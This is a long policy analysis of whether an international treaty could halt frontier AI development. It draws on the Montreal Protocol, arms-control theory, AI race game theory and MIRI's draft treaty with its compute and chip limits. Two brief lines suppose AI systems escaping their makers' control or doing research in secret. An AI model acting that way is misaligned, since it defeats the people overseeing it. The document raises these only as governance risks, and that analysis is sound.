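With the ban, joining becomes worthwhile once seven others are in, and after that everybody wants to join. With fewer than seven, the ban makes the treaty less attractive, because early members lose trade with most of the world. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem by delaying the start. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A fund that paid 2 of a poor country's 5 would also help, because that country would then join after six others instead of seven.

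The table assumes that members would impose the ban even though they would lose trade too. Barrett explains this by leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Members that had closed their own CFC factories did not want foreign ones to take over their customers, so a ban was in their interest anyway. Outsiders could see this, and Barrett writes that the threat alone was enough.

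He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could hold out for a generous limit in that period to escape the penalty. Punishment works better when somebody else gains by inflicting it. In 2003 the European Union was ready to retaliate against illegal American steel tariffs with tariffs on American goods, including Florida oranges. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

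Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* gives a more sceptical account of the treaty's early years. It found that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were entirely consistent with countries acting in their own interest without cooperating. National income and two measures of taste explained most of the differences between countries. This weakens the case for crediting the treaty with the first cuts. It matters less for the later phase-out, which went much further and included countries that had shown little interest in the 1980s. But China and India held out until they were offered money, which also counts somewhat against Barrett's emphasis on trade. The trade threat and the fund probably both mattered, and Barrett himself describes them as stick and carrot in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009).

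### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The treaty's most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) instead found that from 2012 the concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before.

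The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north, where most industry is. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 had begun to contain more of other industrial gases too, and its path led back to eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate emissions from these measurements. Emissions averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in high-altitude winds might account for up to half of the rise. The team also considered whether old foam was leaking faster, but its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years, which seemed improbable. They concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11. Associated Press (2018) quoted an outside scientist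 who called it "rogue production".

Investigators from an environmental group soon found Chinese foam factories using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team including Matt Rigby, one of Montzka's co-authors, used monitoring stations on South Korean and Japanese islands to locate the source more precisely. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The remainder is unexplained because the stations could not detect emissions from most other parts of the world.

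China raided factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions were back to about 52,000 tonnes a year. The other members imposed no penalty on China, which had its own reasons to stop small companies from breaking its law. A government that had ordered the production would have been much harder to persuade.

No one published evidence of the rise until about six years after it began, and the discovery depended on where the monitoring stations happened to be. Coverage may get worse. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. They still cannot explain why the air contains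 more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", and most of them are missing for AI. Substitutes are the clearest example. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only around 2 per cent of its revenue from them. It supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop production. Narrow AI systems, such as ones that only predict protein structures, could replace some uses of frontier AI. But the leading AI companies are selling generality, and there is no safe product that does everything a more capable general model would do.

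The number of producers is a better match. A handful of companies can train frontier models, and fewer countries host them than made CFCs.

Giving up CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancers it prevented. Nobody knows what giving up more capable AI would cost, but governments expect it to bring large gains in medicine, science and economic growth. In the example above, if all nine other countries joined, a country for which giving up the technology cost 12 instead of 5 would get −2 by joining and 0 by staying out. A trade ban twice as costly would lower its payoff for staying out to −9 and force it to join, but it would still be worse off than with no treaty. Barrett warns that harsh trade measures lack legitimacy and may start a trade war if they support an agreement that countries consider unfair.

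Military value is an even bigger difference between AI and CFCs. Many generals think a rival that is ahead in AI would win a war, but no general thought this about the ozone-depleting chemicals that armed forces used to put out fires and clean electronics. A government that fears defeat will accept large trade losses.

The Montreal Protocol also did most of its good despite incomplete compliance. Each tonne of CFCs that a country gave up helped a little, and a few thousand illegal tonnes delayed recovery without preventing it. But if one developer of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, restraint by nearly everyone else might achieve very little. In the example, eight members were enough to make the treaty worth having, but if the benefit required all ten to join, those eight would each lose 5 and gain nothing. The atmosphere also carries evidence of CFC cheating to observatories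 in other countries, and AI has no equivalent. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but neither shows what it is training.

Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly reply that the supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of CFCs was. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, whereas CFCs were simple enough for small Chinese workshops to make illegally. A treaty could therefore let members buy advanced chips and refuse them to everyone else. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, so the idea has precedents. The threat to withhold chips could also be credible for Barrett's reason, since states that had limited their own AI would not want to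 sell an outsider the means to overtake them.

Such a ban would probably work on most countries, which can't make advanced chips and won't be able to soon. China would be harder to pressure, because the United States already restricts the chips China can buy. A treaty could not threaten to take away much more, although it could offer to lift the restrictions if China joined. China is also building its own chip industry, and each year of progress would weaken the threat. The United States would be even harder to pressure, and a ban would hardly be possible without it, because its companies design most of the chips and ASML depends on American parts.

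A chip ban would also be hard to extend to products made with AI, because customs officers can recognise a chip but could not tell whether an imported drug or piece of software came from a forbidden AI model. The ozone negotiators dropped their third trade restriction because of the same weakness. Trade measures could therefore spread an agreement that the United States and China had already made, and make it expensive for other countries to stay out, but they are unlikely to get either of those two to negotiate.

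## Theories of why international control fails or succeeds

Governments have tried to control atomic energy, nuclear weapons, biological and chemical weapons, and ozone-depleting chemicals, with very different results. The biological and chemical bans have separate rows in this comparison because only the chemical ban has inspectors.

| Attempt | Did the major powers agree? | Could others detect cheating? | Did anyone stop violators? | Did control come in time? |
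|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | No | Only with access that Stalin opposed | There was no treaty to violate | No: the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes, but five kept their bombs | Mostly, at declared sites | Sometimes, usually through American pressure | For most countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Rarely | No | No: the Soviet programme grew afterwards |
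| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Large stockpiles, but not small stores | Weakly | Too late for the victims of earlier gas attacks |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | Yes, but sometimes years late | Seldom necessary | After the damage began, but before the worst of it |

Getting countries to sign treaties was easier than making the treaties work. Four of the five proposals became treaties that nearly every country joined, but their success depended on how much they required of key states and on what happened to states that cheated. The Montreal Protocol was the most successful, and the only one that hardly affected any country's military security.

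The last column is discouraging for AI governance because every one of these treaties came after the technology was in use. That delay was tolerable only because the world could survive the early harm.

The five cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Political scientists have therefore studied many more agreements and the incentives behind them.

### The transparency-security trade-off

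An arms race is wasteful because two rivals that arm equally end up poorer and in about the same position relative to each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to an agreement to stop is what inspectors would see besides evidence of compliance. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, which they think is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

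Their model has two states, a host that may arm itself and a rival that wants to prevent this. In each period, the rival either offers a division of whatever is in dispute or takes a costly step of its own, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. The rival may detect a failed attempt, and inspectors make this more likely.

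Inspections under a deal must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating (transparency), but not so much that its rival would gain more by attacking or out-arming it than by keeping the deal (security). If satellites and spies can deter cheating by themselves, the two states can agree without inspectors.

An example with invented numbers shows how both requirements can be met, and how they can fail. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 100 in total, and each state values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit today. Without a deal, an arms race leaves the rival with 65 and the host with 30, and wastes 5. The host can spend 2 a year trying to build a decisive weapon, with a 10 per cent chance of success each year. Success would raise its share to 80. The rival's spies see nothing, so only inspectors can detect the attempt.

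If inspectors catch a failed attempt with probability d, the host compares two amounts:

- Its expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9d) × 5. The 5 is the waste that the deal avoids, and so the most that the deal can offer the host as a reward. The host loses it if the attempt succeeds, which everyone notices, or if inspectors catch a failure.
- Its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × (80 − its share if punished) − 2.

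The host could also expel the inspectors and arm openly. That option is worth about 32.8 to the host (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 − 2/0.9), so a deal must give the host at least that much and can give the rival at most 67.2. If what the inspectors learn would let the rival get more than 67.2 from a conflict, the rival will break the deal.

Now suppose that inspections leak information. Each ten percentage points of detection then shifts 0.3 of the outcome of a conflict from the host to the rival in the mild case, and 0.6 in the severe case.

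| Leakage | Chance of detection | Host's loss from cheating | Host's gain from cheating | Rival's value from breaking the deal | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 65.9 | No, the host cheats |
| Mild | 60% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 66.8 | Yes |
| Mild | 90% | 4.1 | 2.7 | 67.7 | No, the rival breaks it |
| Severe | 30% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 66.8 | No, the host cheats |
| Severe | 60% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 68.6 | No, the rival breaks it |
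| Severe | 90% | 4.1 | 3.0 | 70.4 | No, the rival breaks it |

With mild leakage, any chance of detection from about 54 to 74 per cent satisfies both states. With severe leakage, the rival needs at least a 58 per cent chance of detection, but the host can safely allow no more than 37 per cent, so no level of inspection works.

If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Coe and Vaynman reason that with perfect detection, a state that cheated would gain no military advantage over one that armed without any deal, because its rival would see the arming at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm. Their argument about cheating assumes, however, that a deal doesn't slow the rival's response. During a long halt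 to AI development, companies might dismiss their research teams and put their chips to other uses, and a state that cheated could use the time its rival needed to restart.

### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of his Special Security Office. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. By 1996 he had suspended his weapons programmes, but the office that had concealed them also protected him from assassination, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the 2003 war. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted full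 inspection, but doubtful that this would have prevented the war, given that the United States invaded despite the inspectors' honest report in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have needed inspectors, who might have exposed how few supplies Britain had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that revealing this "bareness of the cupboard" to France would make Britain's promise to defend it look worthless. The United States feared that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

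The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles, is the most useful case for AI because the trade-off between inspection and secrecy eased during the negotiations. In the first round, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, but its officials then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into American stealth and radar factories. The second round produced a narrower plan, in which inspectors watched a single production plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

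The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The severity of a trade-off is also hard to measure, because the evidence is mostly what officials said, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always cite the need to protect secrets. In the INF case, for example, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

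Agreements are also less rare than the paper's title suggests. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A state that had been sure its enemy would cheat may then consider a closely monitored deal worth the risk.

The trade-off explains most of the differences between the historical cases. Stalin had reason to fear a foreign survey of his mines, managed access made chemical weapons inspections safer for the host country, and measuring CFCs in the air above Hawaii revealed no military secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit this pattern well. There should have been no agreement, because spying could not detect enough to verify compliance and inspections would have exposed too much. The United States could accept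 one anyway because it was already giving up its biological weapons.

### How dual-use technology affects inspection

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate them on two scales in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, based on how the equipment looks, how it is made, where it is deployed and how fast it could be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

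They classified 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. Some changed category over time, which gives 29 cases:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements with intrusive inspection | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. The "dead zone" |

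The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks failed. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't a weapon.

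This evidence is useful but limited. Vaynman and Volpe expect only modest prospects in the nuclear and chemical group, so neither a treaty nor a failure there would be strong evidence against their theory. Their clearest prediction rests on the five cases in the dead zone. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Vaynman co-wrote both. They differ on why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks produced SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of military missiles into silos, where they no longer looked like space rockets. Both changes probably helped.

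Technology alone cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT succeeded, since both dealt with uranium and plutonium. The difference was that the Baruch Plan would have opened every country's plants to inspectors, while the NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons.

### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe rate AI poorly on both scales. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and the difference may be visible only in its code. AI is also spreading through armies and economies, so an inspector who could read the code might also learn about much else. In a later chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject an "IAEA for AI" because inspecting an AI model might reveal a great deal about the rest of a country's forces, whereas inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little.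 They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware or giving it technical markers.

The cartel might help with autonomous weapons but would do little about loss of control, since a civilian system could escape its makers' control as easily as a military one. For a halt to frontier AI, the line between civilian and military hardly matters, because the halt would ban both. Inspectors would instead have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use of a data centre. The concentration of advanced chips makes the places to inspect easier to find, but integration would still be a problem, because a large data centre may hold the secrets of banks, hospitals and armed forces.

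Current methods of verifying compliance would require transparency that could compromise national security, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Engineers hope to solve this problem by building equipment that confirms compliance and reveals nothing else, and the paper proposes such a system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, finds that researchers have hardly examined many of the practical questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks verification.

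AI is therefore in the dead zone for now, but the INF sensor is a good reason to doubt Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 claim that the problem is insurmountable. Negotiators reduced a severe trade-off to a mild one in about four years. But their sensor only had to recognise a missile leaving a factory, and working out what a hundred thousand chips are computing is much harder.

### Two kinds of race

Inspection is pointless if a state would rather race than accept a deal that everyone keeps. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries, each of which either develops AGI carefully or races. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either races, both countries' payoffs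 fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

Racing against a careful country is worthwhile if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 20. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost each country 200. If both governments think that racing adds a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, c is 10, and the pay-offs (Country 1's first) are:

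| Added risk of 5% | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been careful. Neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint unless somebody punishes cheating.

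If the governments come to believe that the added risk is 15 per cent, c rises to 30:

| Added risk of 15% | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now neither wants to race if the other is careful. With these numbers, the game changes when the believed risk passes 10 per cent. Game theorists call the new game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Fortune (2026) published an argument that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar case.

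Even so, a stag hunt can end badly, because a country that expects its rival to race should still race. If racing adds a 15 per cent risk, restraint is better only if a government thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint too. The required confidence is inversely proportional to the added risk, so it falls to one in five if racing adds a 50 per cent risk.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That is right if both governments believe they are in the second game and each trusts the other to hold back. Verification could provide some of that trust. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Wagman (2026) also argues,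 in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint depends on confidence that the other side is constrained.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes a bleaker view, in which both governments know the technology is dangerous but race anyway, because only the winner gets the prize while everybody shares the risk. But the country that races also bears that risk. With a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and the same harm if it happens, racing against a careful rival would be worthwhile only if winning were worth over 400 more than losing, which is twice the harm from the catastrophe. The argument is much stronger if each government assumes that the other will race.

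American officials seem to worry about whether China would also pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, and asked whether China would pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, China's answer would make no difference to the American choice. His question therefore makes more sense in a stag hunt, although one interview is weak evidence of what a government believes.

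Beliefs about the value of winning the AI race matter as much as beliefs about catastrophe. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, winning is worth less than many people think. In the example, halving the gap between winner and loser would halve the risk of catastrophe needed to change the game, to 5 per cent.

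The model makes two important simplifications, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limits. In the model, both countries hold the same beliefs. If only one of them feared catastrophe, the other would race, and the fearful one would race in response. The risk is also the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer added more than 10 percentage points of risk in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was already racing.

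The countries can also choose repeatedly. Rivals who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other later, but the arrival of AGI ends the game. In one version, each country picks a speed and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If the added risk is 5 per cent and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts only if careful development earns at least 1.1 more per round than racing does. If the chance of arrival is 50 per cent, careful development must earn at least 10 more. This kind of cooperation is easiest to start while AGI still seems far away, which is also when governments are least worried about it.

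### What treaties achieve

Statistical studies test whether treaties change what states do after they join. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, while those on the environment, human rights, security and several other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve the treaties in this second group.

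The review offers modest support for including penalties in an AI treaty. The states that accept enforcement may be the ones that already meant to comply, in which case their compliance would be wrongly attributed to the penalties. An average over many ordinary treaties is also a poor guide to an unusual one, such as the Montreal Protocol. Still, the review gives little reason to expect much from an AI agreement without penalties.

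More optimistic scholars point out that states keep most of their treaty promises, usually without penalties forcing them to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that compliance is high largely because treaties require little. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A penalty slightly above 1 is enough to deter a state that would gain 1 by breaking a promise, but a gain of 50 requires a penalty above 50, and few treaties have penalties that large.

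The historical cases mostly fit these theories. The NPT was a shallow commitment for the many countries that had never wanted a bomb, and the early CFC cuts were shallow too. The deeper CFC phase-out that followed was backed by trade restrictions and money. The destruction of American and Russian chemical weapons is harder to explain, because nobody seriously threatened to punish either country. But neither valued the weapons much by then, so that commitment may also have been shallow. Depth is difficult to measure because it depends on what a state would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

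A halt to frontier AI would be very deep, so the good record of compliance with shallower treaties is little reassurance.

### Technologies that states chose not to pursue

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states sometimes give up powerful technologies without being forced to. He thinks people underestimate how common this restraint is, partly because technologies that nobody built are easy to forget. History then looks like a series of inventions that were bound to happen.

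Governments and scientists have sometimes held back from new technologies. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, most of his colleagues condemned him and a court later sent him to prison.

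These cases are good evidence against the claim that whatever can be built will be built. They also show that restraint doesn't always need a world authority, since it came mostly from national governments and professional disapproval. However, countries usually had little to gain from these technologies. Missiles could do the bomber's job better, armies had plenty of weapons besides blinding lasers, and a cloned person would give no country an advantage. In the race model, A was not much larger than B. Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb is closer to what an AI halt would require, but Sweden was a small country that could hope for American help in a war.

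Restraint can also be temporary. In 1964 the United States dropped Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile program, partly because ordinary ballistic missiles had made the weapon unnecessary. No treaty stopped anyone else from trying. More than fifty years later, Russia announced that it was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and in October 2025 it reported a successful long-distance test.

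## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Most of the technologies that states have given up were of little use to them, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants them to give up one that they value highly. In the draft treaty it published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose halting the development of more capable general AI until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building specialised AI for medicine, industry or self-driving cars.

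### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, track chips and propose changes to the limits. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

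This would be a supranational body for every member except the United States and China, because the council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. The United States and China must both approve every challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either could also block a ruling that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

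An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had no such vetoes. The draft, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave these powers to an International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's council would have had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and a simple majority could have ordered an inspection anywhere.

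Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) predate both drafts. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres backed the idea the following month. OpenAI's agency would have inspected companies and enforced safety standards while development continued, whereas MIRI's would have stopped development. By November 2025 MIRI had given up the agency's independence, which makes the treaty easier for the two leading powers to accept but much harder to enforce against them.

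### The limits

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, including any that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Training a model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
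| Keeping AI chips outside a monitored site | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Banned |

The technical body could grant exceptions, for example for safety tests or medical AI.

These limits are low. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 above 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, so they set the compute limit below the level at which they expect danger. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Old models would stay in use because anyone can download many of them and no government could recall the copies.

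The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format, or about 10¹⁵ at half speed. At half speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals owned that many.

### How better algorithms would undo the limits

A fixed limit on compute would control less every year if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²², the level at which no reporting is required, after about 4.2 years.

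| Years from now | Compute needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | 14 months |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 1 week | 4 months |

The problem would begin well before the fourth year, because anyone may keep 16 chips without monitoring. At first, someone violating the treaty with 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level of capability, but two years later they would need only twelve weeks. To keep the original two-year delay, the council could continue lowering the limits, but it would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would cover ordinary computers a year or two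 later.

Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be dangerous with current algorithms. If training a dangerous model now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, that requirement would take 8.4 years to fall to 10²², which is still short for a halt that might have to last decades.

The threefold rate might not continue under a treaty, because it comes from years in which thousands of researchers could test ideas on large clusters. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that several of the most important improvements give different benefits at different scales, so a rate measured on large models may be wrong for small ones. But he also cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Progress can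 also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by about 7.2 times, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. A completely different way of building AI might need so few chips that a treaty controlling chips would not stop it.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They would limit work on more capable or cheaper general AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision.

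How much this would slow progress depends on how much research effort declined. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier research would drop to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the hundredfold fall in compute would take 42 years instead of 4.2. If it still produced a third of the progress, the fall would take less than 13 years. The shorter estimate seems more realistic because companies probably try the most promising ideas first, but it doesn't account for any research that AI systems might do in secret.

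The research ban may also conflict with American free speech law. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher (2025) accepted in a talk to AI safety researchers, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is still unclear whether the ban would be constitutional.

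### Finding the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and put it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration | Difficulty of finding it |
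|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, similar to the average American home, so a hundred thousand of them use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a cluster that size. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power and could hide a data centre. For smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and offers to buy the chips.

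The dates in the table do not match the treaty's deadline. The text sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Scher and colleagues defend the limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, but they say the limit may have to fall to eight.

Smuggled chips are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1,000 of these chips, 1 per cent of the lower estimate, stayed hidden in one place, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. A search that found 99 per cent of the smuggled chips could therefore still fail.

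New chips are easier to follow. Scher thought in 2025 that about three factories made the main processors for nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that left them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory these chips need. China's growing chip industry will add sites to monitor, but a chip factory is very hard to hide.

### Checking what the chips are doing

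Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from inference (running a finished model). Training on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than inference does. Engineers could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and leave only slow connections between the groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this protection, which is one reason the treaty restricts research on them.

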